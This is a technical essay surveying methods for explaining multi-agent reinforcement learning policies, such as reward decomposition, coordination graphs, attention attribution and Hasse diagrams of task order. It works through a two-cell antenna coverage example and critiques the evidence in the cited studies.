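Sometimes several rules fit the same observation and action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a simulated rescue task in which an engineer clears rubble, a medic treats victims, and neither observes the whole area. An engineer that moves east may be exploring or heading for rubble. The paper's method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then gives the tests that the tree applied in the current state to a language model, which writes the explanation. If the tests concern only unexplored rooms, the engineer is probably exploring.

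A human expert checked 20 explanations that GPT-4 wrote for ambiguous states in which the agent was exploring. When GPT-4 received the decision tree's tests, 90% of the explanations identified the agent's strategy correctly, but only 35% identified its exact goal. When it received examples of the agent's behaviour instead, none identified the strategy correctly. The agents followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the correct answers. The method explained one agent at a time.

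### What could A expect from shrinking?

Rules and attributions describe when A shrinks its coverage, but not what it gains by doing so. A contrastive explanation shows the gain by comparing shrinking with an alternative, such as keeping the current coverage. A doesn't observe B's load, so the expected reward of each action is an average over B's two possible loads.

| B's load, when A's is high | Probability | B's action | Reward if A shrinks | Reward if A keeps |
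|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | Expand | 90 | 65 |
| High | 0.2 | Shrink | 45 | 55 |
| **Expected reward** | | | **81** | **63** |

The expected reward is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 45 = 81 for shrinking and 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 55 = 63 for keeping. An explanation from A's point of view could therefore be "A shrank because, under high load, shrinking has an expected reward of 81, against 63 for keeping."

A could learn both figures without ever receiving B's load. During training, it would only need to average the shared reward for each action over the cases in which its own load was high. It would need to try both actions, because a log of the finished policy could supply only the figure of 81.

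How literally we can take this explanation depends on the learning algorithm. An agent that estimates Q(s, a) for each action and picks the highest chooses by comparing expected rewards. Other algorithms train a policy that outputs action probabilities directly. For these, the expected rewards explain why training favoured an action, not how the policy computes its output. With centralised training, the value function may also take B's load as an input, and it would then give 90 against 65 when that load is low. Quoting those figures as A's reason would wrongly imply that A knew B's load.

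The 81 and 63 also depend on B's policy. Suppose B always kept its coverage early in training. With A's load high and B's low, shrinking would have earned A 55 and keeping 60, so A would have had a reason to keep. An explanation built from old training data could therefore give the wrong reason for A's current action, even if every number in the data were correct.

### Dividing the expected reward into parts

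Reward decomposition makes the comparison more informative when the reward has several components. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, credit the idea to work by Juozapaitis and colleagues from 2019. If the reward is a sum r = r₁ + … + r_K, the agent can learn a separate value function for each component, and the total is

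Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + … + Q_K(s, a)

To explain why an agent preferred action a to action a′, we subtract Qₖ(s, a′) from Qₖ(s, a) for each component k. The differences show which components a gains or loses on relative to a′.

Terra and colleagues studied antenna agents whose reward was decomposed into coverage (signal strength above −110 dBm, weighted 0.6) and quality (SINR above 13 dB, weighted 0.4). Suppose, with invented numbers, that lowering the beam has an expected reward 0.02 higher than leaving it alone, made up of a gain of 0.06 in quality and a loss of 0.04 in coverage. An operator who thinks coverage deserves more weight could then object to the trade-off, which they could not have seen from the total alone.

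This divides the reward by type of outcome, not by agent. A gain in quality may come from the antenna's own tilt, a neighbour's response, or both.

### Forecasting the outcome at each step

An expected total also doesn't show when the rewards arrive. This matters for antennas that move 1° at a time, since a change may take several steps to bring a benefit. Temporal Policy Decomposition, the method of Ruggeri and colleagues, forecasts a chosen outcome separately for each future step. The outcome can be the reward, one of its components, or an event such as a dropped call. For an event, the forecast is a probability.

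Write O_h(s, a) for the expected outcome h steps after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. With discount factor γ, the usual value function is

Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

The method first learns the discounted total up to each step, Q_h, and then recovers the individual forecasts by subtraction:

O_h(s, a) = [Q_h(s, a) − Q_{h−1}(s, a)] / γ^h

Learning the totals first lets the method use data from a policy that explores. Learning each O_h directly would require runs that follow the policy being explained. Those runs may contain few examples of actions the policy does not choose, and a contrastive explanation needs forecasts for those actions too.

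Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on one simulated taxi, which had to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel. Each attempted move used one unit of fuel and had a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the forecasts showed a probable pick-up at steps 4–5 and a drop-off at about steps 9–10. With 9 units, they showed the taxi refuelling first and picking up the passenger from about step 18. The forecasts thus showed the policy's plan and the fuel level at which the plan changed.

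In another state, the policy moved the taxi south, although the taxi then had a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. If it had moved east, it would have refuelled first. The comparison showed that the eastern route eventually carried a similar risk and also lost more reward to movement and refuelling. The researchers suggest using such explanations to adjust the reward, for example by changing the penalty for running out of fuel.

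The researchers compared the forecasts with exact values, which they could calculate because the simulation was small. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every event, and they conclude that the explanations are reliable. However, the largest error in a forecast probability was between 0.12 and 0.28, depending on the event, for actions the policy chose, and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it rejected. Half of a contrastive explanation depends on the forecast for the rejected action, which could occasionally be badly wrong.

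*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) describes a closely related method, which changes the agent's own value network to output the next N expected rewards and changes the training loss to match.

Neither the taxi experiment nor its theory covers a team. The proof that the forecasts converge assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the environment's rules stay fixed. For a cell, the neighbours' reactions would appear in the forecasts as chance, much as traffic does for the taxi. If a neighbour received a new policy, the forecasts would need retraining even though the cell had not changed. Ruggeri and colleagues name radio networks as a future application. Ruggeri's thesis, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Optimization* (2025), evaluated two existing explanation methods on antenna tilt, but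 only for a single agent. One explained which states lead to which actions, and the other the agent's long-term goal. The thesis treated the contributions of several agents separately, with a different method.

### When a sound reason leads to a poor outcome

Now suppose both cells have a high load. A's observation is the same as before, so it shrinks for the same reason (81 against 63). But B also shrinks, and the reward is 45. It would have been 55 if A had kept its coverage.

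"A shrank because this has the higher expected reward" is still a correct explanation of A's action, but it does not explain why only 45% of users got good service. Explaining that requires mentioning B's high load and B's decision to shrink, neither of which A observed. Here it would be false to say that A shrank because this improved service, since shrinking led to worse service than keeping would have.

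Mixing up the two explanations could lead to a bad repair. An operator who sees the reward of 45 and concludes that A's decision was a mistake might make A keep its coverage whenever its load is high. This would help in the one case in five where B's load is also high, but it would reduce the average reward when A's load is high from 81 to 63. Giving A information about B's load could help more. A could then keep its coverage when both loads are high and shrink it when only its own is, for an expected reward of 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 55 = 83, provided B's policy stayed the same.

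### Can one agent's view explain the joint policy directly?

No published method appears to explain a joint policy directly from one agent's view. Besides the thesis on coordinated antennas, the closest work includes Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Their method, PEIM, displays agents' recent decisions with the features that influenced them. They used it on trained teams in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of combat scenarios from a strategy game, to identify individual behaviour, such as fleeing, and collaborative strategies, such as several units attacking the same target. The explanations are local, but an analyst generally needs to know several units' targets to recognise a joint attack.

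The existing parts could be combined into a more direct explanation. For the two cells, it might read: "A shrank because its load was high. In such cases B expands four times out of five, and shrinking then gives 90, while keeping would give 65. Otherwise B shrinks too, and keeping would have been better by 10." The first sentence needs only A's observation and policy. The rest needs B's policy and past records from both cells, but an engineer could compile those figures once and store them at A. A's observation would then be enough to select the right explanation, with B's action given as a probability, until B's policy or the usual pattern of loads changed.

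## Which neighbouring agents shaped the action?

The explanations so far treated B's behaviour as random. In many networks, though, neighbouring agents can exchange information before they act, so B's situation can directly change A's action, and an operator may want to know which neighbours made a difference. The layout of the network helps narrow the search, since two antennas at opposite ends of a city, for example, share no users and barely interfere with each other. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the more general point that the outcome of an agent's action often depends on only some of the other agents.

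### A value for each pair of neighbours

In a coordination graph, each agent is a point, and an edge joins two agents if their actions affect each other's results.

Suppose the team's reward is a sum of local results. Some results depend on one cell's action, and others, such as the service along a border, depend on the actions of the two cells that share it. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the value of a joint action splits in the same way:

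Q(s, **a**) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ)

The first sum runs over the agents and the second over the edges. *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines coordination graphs by this formula and lists sensor networks, wind farms and mobile networks among the systems the formula can approximate. The formula is exact for a single time step if the reward splits this way. Over longer periods it is usually an approximation, because a change at B alters the situation of B's other neighbours, whose later actions may affect B and eventually A. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) averages the terms instead of adding them, and notes that without edges only a separate value for each agent remains. Results that depend on three cells at once need terms for groups larger than pairs.

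With sixteen possible tilts per cell, each edge needs a table of 16 × 16 = 256 values for each situation. If each of 27 cells had six neighbours, the 81 edges would need about 21,000 values per situation, whereas a single table for all the cells would need one value for each of the 3 × 10³² joint actions.

### How messages settle the joint action

The agents still have to find the joint action with the highest total. A common method, max-plus, does this by passing messages along the edges. For each action that agent j could take, agent i sends the best total that it and the agents behind it could achieve:

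μᵢ→ⱼ(aⱼ) = max over aᵢ of [ Qᵢ(aᵢ) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) + Σ μₖ→ᵢ(aᵢ) ]

The last sum covers the messages that i has received from its neighbours other than j. After several rounds, each agent adds its own value to the incoming messages and picks the action with the highest total. This finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops and no two joint actions tie for best. Most mobile networks have graphs with loops, so for them the result is approximate.

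In the two-cell network, let A's load be high and B's low, and put the whole reward into the edge's table:

| | B keeps | B expands |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 60 | 65 |
| **A shrinks** | 55 | 90 |

B sends A the values 65 if A keeps its coverage and 90 if A shrinks it, so A shrinks it. Suppose a third cell, C, borders B but not A, and B's expansion would lower the team's total by 40 because of interference in C. Expanding would then be worth only 25 (65 − 40) if A keeps its coverage and 50 (90 − 40) if A shrinks it. B does better by not expanding, which is worth 60 if A keeps its coverage and 55 if A shrinks it. B sends those values instead, and A keeps its coverage.

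C changed A's action even though no edge connects them. A's record contains only the numbers 60 and 55 from B, so an operator using that record to explain the action could correctly name B as the sender but could not identify C. The operator would need the messages that B received to trace the reason further.

### Reading an edge's table

An edge's table can show whether two agents' actions suit each other. In the example, shrinking and expanding together is worth 90, far more than any other pair. But 90 includes what each action achieves on its own. To isolate the effect of the combination, we compare all four entries:

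90 − 55 − 65 + 60 = 30

Compared with both cells keeping their coverage, shrinking only A's loses 5 points and expanding only B's gains 5. Doing both gains 30, all of it from the combination, because the separate effects cancel out. A positive result indicates a preference for the pair of actions, and a negative one indicates avoidance.

This step matters because many different edge tables can produce the same team value. *Action Dependency Graphs* points out that the agents' separate terms can move into the edge terms, and that several graphs may fit one value function. Suppose A also has an edge to a cell D. If we added 20 to both entries for "A shrinks" in the A–B table and subtracted 20 from the matching entries in the A–D table, every joint action would keep the same total. The A–B edge would appear to favour shrinking more strongly, but the four-entry comparison would still give 30.

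Bouton and colleagues applied coordination graphs to antenna tilt in 2021. They used expert knowledge of the network to choose the edges and neural networks to represent the edge values. Cells shared parameters and learned from local updates, which let the method scale to more than two hundred agents. It outperformed the other methods in their simulations. Later antenna designs also use graph neural networks, but the 2021 system is easier to explain in one respect, because each edge has its own value for every pair of tilts.

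*Explainable AI for Multi-Agent Control Problem* examined such values in coordinated antenna agents and found that the agents consistently preferred some interactions with neighbours and avoided others. This suggests that the values contain regular patterns that an engineer could inspect. However, raw edge values can show a pattern even where the combination has no effect of its own, so the four-entry comparison is worth making before describing a pattern as coordination.

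Another way to find a neighbour's influence is to compare an agent's action before and after coordination. *Context-Aware Sparse Deep Coordination Graphs* (2021) does this in a simulated task in which agents scan targets. Agent 8's own value function gave target 1 the highest value, but after coordinating with the others, the agent scanned target 2, which gave the best solution for that situation. An explanation of agent 8's choice therefore has to mention the other agents.

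The same paper gradually removed edges from trained graphs to test how much they mattered. Its own method performed worse as edges were removed, but the earlier *Deep Coordination Graphs* method performed the same however many edges remained. So an edge shows only that the design allows two agents to coordinate, and they may not be doing so.

### Finding the links that matter in a graph network

A graph neural network has no edge tables to read. Each agent converts its observation into a list of numbers and sends this to its neighbours. The receiving agent combines the lists and uses the result to choose an action. In a graph attention network, the combination is a weighted sum:

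hᵢ′ = Σ αᵢⱼ φ(hⱼ)

Here hⱼ is agent j's list, φ is a learned transformation, and αᵢⱼ is the attention weight that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and change with the situation. *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs* uses this kind of attention to learn the coordination graph itself, with weights in place of edges that are either present or absent. In *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), each agent instead learns a mask of zeros and ones over its local graph, and a zero removes a link.

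With more than one layer, agents indirectly take in information about agents they cannot reach, as *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) notes. A's attention to B may therefore reflect something B received from C. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (2024) handles this by following each route through the layers to the agent whose output needs explaining. In outline, if B gives C a weight of 0.6 in the first layer and A gives B a weight of 0.5 in the second, the route from C to A counts for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This calculation needs B's weights as well as A's.

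Several general-purpose explainers pick out the important links after training. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) compares three of them. GraphMask either keeps or drops each link, searching for the smallest set that keeps the network's output close to the original. GNNExplainer scores each link between 0 and 1, searching for the scores that preserve the most information about the output. AttentionExplainer reports the attention weights.

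The researchers trained teams of three, four and five simulated robots on tasks in which the robots could not observe one another:

- In *blind navigation*, each robot observed its own position, velocity and goal, and had to reach the goal without collisions.
- In *blind passage*, the team had to get through a narrow gap in a wall and into formation on the other side.
- In *blind discovery*, at least two robots had to meet at a hidden landmark, which a robot could detect only from nearby.

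Every robot could communicate with every other, and the policies had a single attention layer.

To score an explanation, Kailas and colleagues removed links and measured how much the policy's output changed. Positive fidelity is the change after removing the links in the explanation, so a high value means those links were necessary. Negative fidelity is the change after keeping *only* those links, so a low value means they were sufficient. Suppose A shrinks with probability 0.9. If this falls to 0.3 without B's link, and to 0.85 with only B's link, the positive fidelity is 0.6 and the negative fidelity is 0.05. The difference, 0.55, is the delta fidelity. A fourth measure, unfaithfulness, compares the full output distributions with and without the other links. It is 0 when they match and approaches 1 as they diverge.

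With ordinary training, GNNExplainer had the best delta fidelity and GraphMask tended to have the worst. AttentionExplainer was slightly better than GNNExplainer on unfaithfulness in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four.

### Training agents to concentrate their attention

Kailas and colleagues then added the entropy of the attention weights to the training loss. This penalises agents for spreading their attention evenly, so they concentrate on a few neighbours. AttentionExplainer improved on every measure and became the best of the three. GraphMask's negative fidelity improved, but its positive fidelity got worse. The results for GNNExplainer were mixed.

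The paper supports the idea with a proof that even attention minimises the distance between the explanation and the links it leaves out. It defines that distance as Σ |2αᵢⱼ − 1|, which stays constant until one weight exceeds one half. For an agent in a team of three, weights of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) give the same distance, although the second set has lower entropy. We therefore learn little from the proof about agents that divide their attention between two important neighbours, and the experiments are the better evidence.

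Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss of performance in general. Their results vary widely between episodes, and some averages did get worse:

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | With the entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 5 robots: reached goal | 80% | 90% |
| Passage, 4 robots: reached goal | 69% | 100% |
| Passage, 4 robots: reward | 44.5 | 32.1 |
| Passage, 4 robots: episodes without collisions between robots | 58% | 32% |
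| Discovery, 4 robots: steps to finish | 95 | 135 |

An operator who adopts the penalty should check performance as well as the explanations. AttentionExplainer's advantage also shrank when the researchers put trained policies into larger teams of up to eight robots, where GNNExplainer did about as well.

The study scored explanations of the whole team's output, which required every robot's observations. With a single attention layer, one robot's action depends only on its own observation and the messages it received, so explaining that action would require a log of both, not just of the robot's own sensors. Larger networks with only local links remain untested, since every pair of robots in these small teams had a link.

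### Did the receiving agent use the message?

Attribution methods can also treat a message as one more input to the policy. Meli, Morasso and colleagues tried this in *What are you saying?* with three simulated robots that had to reach three targets without colliding. In one version, each robot learned to send the others a message of two numbers. This version had the smallest drops in reward during training, which suggests that the messages were useful.

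The researchers applied integrated gradients, a method that moves the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to its actual value and adds up each feature's effect on the output. The method attributed no significant part of the robot's action to the messages. The action depended mostly on the robot's own velocity and the position of a target.

Meli and colleagues then recorded the robots' positions, velocities and messages over time and ran causal discovery, which tests whether two variables remain related after accounting for others. This time they found links between the messages of different robots. For robots 0 and 1, each robot's messages were also linked to the other's position and velocity. These two robots were heading for targets close together, and the researchers conclude that the robots had learned to communicate to avoid a collision.

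These results are hard to reconcile, because a message can change a robot's movement only through the robot's actions, now or later. Perhaps many small effects added up over time. The attributions cover only one robot. The causal links come from recordings rather than an experiment, and the method assumes that the recordings include every common cause. The researchers describe their tests as preliminary.

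It is hard to tell which neighbours shaped an action partly because a message can be informative without having any effect. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) distinguishes positive signalling, where a message reflects what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, where the message changes the receiver's behaviour. For example, a cell might accurately report its load to a neighbour that ignores the report.

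A direct test is to change the message and see whether the receiver's action changes. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) proposes a measure of this kind, the causal influence of communication. For each situation, it calculates

Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [ p(a | m) / p(a) ]

over all messages m and actions a, and then averages over situations. The probability p(a | m) comes from giving message m to the receiver's policy while its observation stays the same. Suppose B sends "quiet" or "busy" with equal probability. If A shrinks after "quiet" and keeps after "busy", the influence is 1 bit (with logarithms to base 2). If A ignores the message, it is 0.

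The formula can give a misleading result when the sender is deterministic. If B always sends "quiet" in a given situation, p(m) is 1 for that message and the result is 0, even if "busy" would have changed A's action. To explain a single decision, an engineer would have to choose probabilities for the alternative messages or compare A's response to each one. Either method requires A's policy, A's observation and the list of possible messages, but no records from B. It can show that B's message affected A's action, but not why B sent it.

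### Is an attention weight a reason?

In *Interpretable Attention-Based Multi-Agent PPO for Latency Spike Resolution in 6G RAN Slicing* (2026), Fatehi, Rahmani Ghourtani and colleagues present AE-MAPPO, a system for mobile networks that relies on attention for its explanations. A separate agent controls each of three network slices, for urgent low-delay traffic, mobile broadband and connected devices. The agents coordinate through a shared attention module with six parts, including one that weights features of the current state and another that weights interference between slices. AE-MAPPO uses the weights to allocate resources and logs them for the operator.

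In the paper's case study, the delay in the urgent slice rose to 1.15 milliseconds, above its limit of 1 millisecond. The attention weights pointed to an overflowing buffer (0.89) and interference from the broadband slice (0.76). AE-MAPPO raised the urgent slice's share of power from 25% to 42% and cut broadband's from 45% to 30%. The urgent slice's delay fell to 0.98 milliseconds, while broadband's rose from 12 to 18 milliseconds. The paper reports that resolving the problem took 0.8 minutes, compared with an average of 11.5 minutes for manual troubleshooting.

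Fatehi and colleagues argue that the explanations are faithful because the same weights select the action and appear in the explanation. This rules out one kind of error, since the operator sees the numbers the policy used rather than a surrogate's approximation of them. But changing a weight might not change the action. Suppose agent A gives its neighbour B a weight of 0.8 and its neighbour C a weight of 0.2, and both report a load of 90%. The weighted average is 90%, and it stays 90% if we swap the weights, so A acts in the same way. Although A used the 0.8 in its computation, that weight doesn't show that B mattered more than C.

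AE-MAPPO's training also rewards "faithfulness", which the paper defines as the correlation between the attention weights and the sensitivity of the slices' total score to each feature of the state. This sensitivity concerns the outcome, not the action. If poor radio conditions lower the score whatever the agents do, the training would reward attention to radio conditions even when they have no effect on the allocation. The paper reports an explainability score of 89%, but no experiment testing whether changing an attention weight changes the allocation.

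The dispute over attention began with models that classify text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights in recurrent models, which read text in sequence, correlated only weakly with the effect of removing each word. They also found very different sets of weights that produced almost the same output. For one negative film review, the model's attention highlighted the word "waste", but a different set of weights that highlighted "was" gave the same prediction.

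Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the alternative weights came from a separate search for each text, not from a model trained to produce them. They also argued that attention can be one explanation without being the only one. In one test, they gave the original model's weights to a simpler model that processed each word separately. In predicting from hospital discharge summaries whether patients had diabetes, the simpler model had an F1 score of 0.75 with those weights, 0.70 with weights it learned itself, 0.50 with alternative weights from a model trained to produce them, and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered. On two news datasets, however, models with equal weights did almost as well as models with learned attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention explains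 nothing where the model doesn't need it.

Jain and Wallace found that attention matched other measures of importance much better in simple models that encode each word separately than in recurrent models, where the representation of one word also contains information about the words around it. The attention weight on a position in a recurrent model therefore doesn't reflect only the word there. The robots in Kailas and colleagues' study resemble the simpler case, because each robot's observation enters the attention layer separately. After several rounds of messages between agents, however, agent B's representation also contains information from agent C, which makes the weight on B harder to interpret.

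More recent work favours experiments over inspecting attention weights. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews evidence that removing words with high attention often had little effect, while removing words with low attention sometimes caused severe failures, and concludes that raw weights do not by themselves establish causal importance. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes a suitable test for language models, which is to shift part of the attention (16–24% in its experiments), confirm the shift, and check whether the behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

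The best evidence for attention in teams comes from a related test in which Kailas and colleagues scored the attention weights by changing the links. Their results support attention as an explanation in small teams trained with the entropy penalty and using one round of communication. AE-MAPPO also rewards concentrated attention, so it may share the benefit, but its architecture is different and nobody appears to have tested it this way. To test it, an engineer could replay the case study and move the 0.76 attention weight from broadband interference to other inputs, changing nothing else. If the system still cut broadband's power from 45% to 30%, that weight would not explain the cut.

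## What can be explained when every agent's record is available?

Suppose an operator has the logs of both cells and wants to know when A shrinks while B expands. The operator can compare the loads at the time steps with that joint action to the loads at all other steps, and find that it occurs when A's load is high and B's is low. A's log alone records A's load but not B's load or actions, so the operator couldn't find the second half of this condition or tell which steps to compare.

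### A graph of the joint policy

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* applied this kind of comparison to teams in 2022. It treats the team as one decision-maker and uses many runs to build a policy graph. The graph is much like the Overcooked-AI ones, except that each arrow is a joint action and each node is an abstract joint state, which combines yes-or-no predicates for every agent, such as "has detected the victim".

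In one example, a drone and two ground robots must rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire. Six predicates per robot allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 joint states, but the trained team reached only 63. The method summarises the policy by finding the most probable path from the start to the end of the mission and listing which robots completed each task. In this case, the drone and a ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire.

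The method can also use the graph to answer "when", "why not" and "what" questions about several agents at once. For "when" questions, it applies Hayes and Shah's logical reduction to joint states instead of one robot's states. For "why not" questions, it compares the state in question with those in which the agents do take the action. For "what" questions, it reports the agents' most frequent relevant action.

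A direct extension of the single-robot method gave poor answers. Its explanation of when the drone rescues the victim included an irrelevant detail, whether a ground robot had detected the fire, and left out that the drone needs a ground robot's help. The 2022 method therefore uses a filter, in which a person specifies which agents and predicates matter for each task and what cooperation the task requires. In the user study, 116 participants answered an average of 5.2 of 6 questions correctly with the filtered answers and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. But the person who writes the filter supplies some of the information about cooperation, so the method is unlikely to reveal cooperation that nobody expected.

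### Why not in a different order?

An operator may also ask why the team didn't complete its tasks in some other order. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2023) describes a way to answer such questions from a similar graph. The operator lists tasks in the desired order and names the agents for each. A model checker, a program that searches a graph exhaustively, then looks for a path that fits the list.

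If the search succeeds, the order is possible under the policy. If it fails, the order may still be possible, because the graph contains only what happened in the recorded runs. The method therefore restarts the team from the states that fit the request best so far, adds the new data and searches again. The experiments used 10 extra runs of up to 50 steps each. If the second search also fails, the method finds the first task that cannot go ahead and works out what distinguishes the states in which the team did complete it. It then corrects the request and continues to the next failure.

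For example, a user might want robots 1 and 2 to remove the obstacle first, robot 1 to rescue the victim next, and robots 2 and 3 to fight the fire last. The explanation is that this plan fails because the robots must put out the fire before removing the obstacle, and because robot 1 needs robot 3's help with the victim. In a study with 88 participants, people answered 3.1 of 4 follow-up questions correctly on average with such explanations, compared with 0.6 with an adapted single-agent method. That method reports only the first failure, so it could not have provided the answers to questions that depended on a later one.

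### Merging separate records

In a decentralised team, no controller holds the joint state, so an explainer must first merge the agents' records. Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that merging can leave out part of the policy or produce behaviour that never occurred. The method that Boggess and colleagues presented at AAAI 2026 avoids the second problem by specifying the order of events only as far as the records support it.

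It starts with each agent's own states, actions and rewards, and extracts the tasks that the agent completed, in order. The agents have no common clock, but the method assumes that agents who share a task complete it at the same moment, so shared tasks connect their records. Here is an invented example with four agents:

| Agent | Completed tasks, in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | A |
| 2 | A, C |
| 3 | B |
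| 4 | C, D |

The method builds a diagram from these records in three steps:

1. Go through each agent's tasks in order. Add a node for each new task and label it with the agent. If the task already has a node, add the agent to its label.
2. Draw an arrow to each task from the agent's previous task, or from a common starting point if it was the agent's first.
3. Remove every arrow that a longer route makes unnecessary.

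Agent 4's first task is C, so the second step draws an arrow from the start to C. Agent 2's record already provides the route from the start through A to C, so the third step removes the direct arrow. This leaves two branches:

- start → A (agents 1 and 2) → C (agents 2 and 4) → D (agent 4)
- start → B (agent 3)

This is a Hasse diagram, a drawing of a partial order, in which some pairs of items have no fixed sequence. A came before C and C before D, but B could have happened at any point. No one could tell from a single agent's record that A came before D, because no record contains both. We know the order only because agents 2 and 4 worked on C together.

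Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram includes all of each agent's tasks in their recorded order. Each diagram covers only one run, so to describe what a team usually does, they simulate many runs and report the most frequent diagrams.

### "Must" and "may"

To answer "When do agents 2 and 4 complete C?", the method searches the diagrams from many runs for those in which these agents completed C. It lists any task with no route to or from C as an uncertain condition. It then describes each node by yes-or-no features, such as whether A is complete, and counts the uncertain ones as true to avoid missing a possible requirement. Finally, it finds the shortest logical expression that separates the nodes in which agents 2 and 4 complete C from the rest, and writes "must" for the certain conditions and "may" for the uncertain ones.

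For the records above, A would be a "must" and B a "may", as in the paper's sample answer. If the user asks why agents 2 and 4 don't complete C when only A is complete, the method compares that situation with the successful runs, and its answer is that B *may* need to be completed. If the user asks what happens after C, the method lists the tasks that directly follow C as certain (here D) and the unordered ones as possible (here B).

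"Must" is a strong word for this evidence, because the arrow from A to C shows only that agent 2 did A earlier. If agent 2 did A first in every run out of habit, the answer would still list A as a requirement. Testing whether C could go ahead without A would require preventing A in a simulation.

For each part of the sample answer, we can now check whether a single agent could have observed it. The paper doesn't specify who completed A, so the entries for A rely on the invented records.

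| Condition for agents 2 and 4 to complete C | In agent 2's record? | In agent 4's record? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 must complete C | Yes | Only if agent 2 was in view |
| Agent 4 must complete C | Only if agent 4 was in view | Yes |
| A must be completed | Yes, because agent 2 took part | Only if A was in view |
| B may need to be completed | Only if B was in view | Only if B was in view |

In three of the four domains that Boggess and colleagues tested, agents could see only one grid cell in each direction, so tasks elsewhere would usually be out of view. Agent 2's records from many runs could still supply most of the "must" conditions, but B would not appear in those records and so would not be marked as uncertain. The answer also does not give agent 4's reason for acting if agent 4 never observed A.

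The method also has to identify which agents completed each task. It does this using changes in each agent's state and individual reward, which in these domains rises when the agent completes a task. In a network with one shared reward, the same rise would appear in every agent's log, so an engineer would have to define tasks from the state instead, for example "cell B is no longer congested", and decide which cells took part.

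### Results in four domains

Boggess and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds: search and rescue, foraging for food, a warehouse, and a maze in which some agents must stand on pressure plates to open doors for others. They trained agents with a centralised algorithm (SEAC) and with one in which each agent learns independently (IA2C), and recorded 100 runs of each team.

No earlier method explained decentralised teams, so a comparison method was built for the study. It summarises each agent in a separate policy graph, answers questions for each agent with the method of Hayes and Shah, and pools the answers. It therefore shows the result of explaining a team one member at a time. The table covers the largest teams trained with SEAC, and its last three columns count the conditions in answers to "when" questions.

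| Domain (agents, tasks) | Nodes per Hasse diagram | Nodes in the separate graphs | "Must" | "May" | Pooled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue (9, 7) | 8 | 534 | 9 | 2 | 54 |
| Foraging (9, 9) | 10 | 723 | 13 | 11 | 104 |
| Warehouse (4, 19) | 20 | 1,274 | 0 | 153 | 267 |
| Pressure plates (7, 6) | 7 | 265 | 8 | 3 | 20 |

The node counts overstate how compact the Hasse diagrams are, because each diagram covers one run while the separate graphs cover all 100. In search and rescue, every run produced a different diagram, so showing them all would take 800 nodes, more than the 534 in the separate graphs. Boggess and colleagues point out that the number of arrows per diagram took only six different values across the 100 diagrams. That shows some regularity, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can put the tasks in quite different orders.

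The answers to "when" questions are a fairer comparison, since both methods drew on all 100 runs, and the shorter answers are a real improvement in three of the domains. In the warehouse, however, the answer lists 153 things that may matter and none that must, so it explains very little. Boggess and colleagues attribute this to how independently the robots worked. The warehouse diagrams average 20 nodes and 19 arrows, which is consistent with four robots that have separate lists of deliveries and no shared task. Antennas that adjust their tilts without completing a task together could well produce the same result.

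Results were similar for agents trained independently with IA2C. For nine search-and-rescue robots, there were 5 "must" and 5 "may" conditions, compared with 45 in the pooled answers. IA2C did not converge in the larger foraging and warehouse tasks, so the results for those tasks come from smaller teams.

### Did the explanations help people?

In the first of two user studies, 20 participants answered questions about which robots did which tasks, how likely this was, and in what order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the separate graphs. The new summaries showed the three most frequent plans, with the Hasse diagrams converted into a table of robots and tasks and a list of ordering rules. Participants rated the new summaries higher for completeness but not significantly higher on the other six measures, including understanding and trust.

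Boggess and colleagues suggest that separate graphs can mislead because each highlights its own agent's most likely sequence. In the two-cell network, suppose instead that both loads are high 20% of the time, only A's is high 40% of the time, and only B's is high the other 40%. Each cell then shrinks 60% of the time, so two separate summaries would both highlight "shrink". But the cells shrink together only 20% of the time, the least common of the three joint actions that occur.

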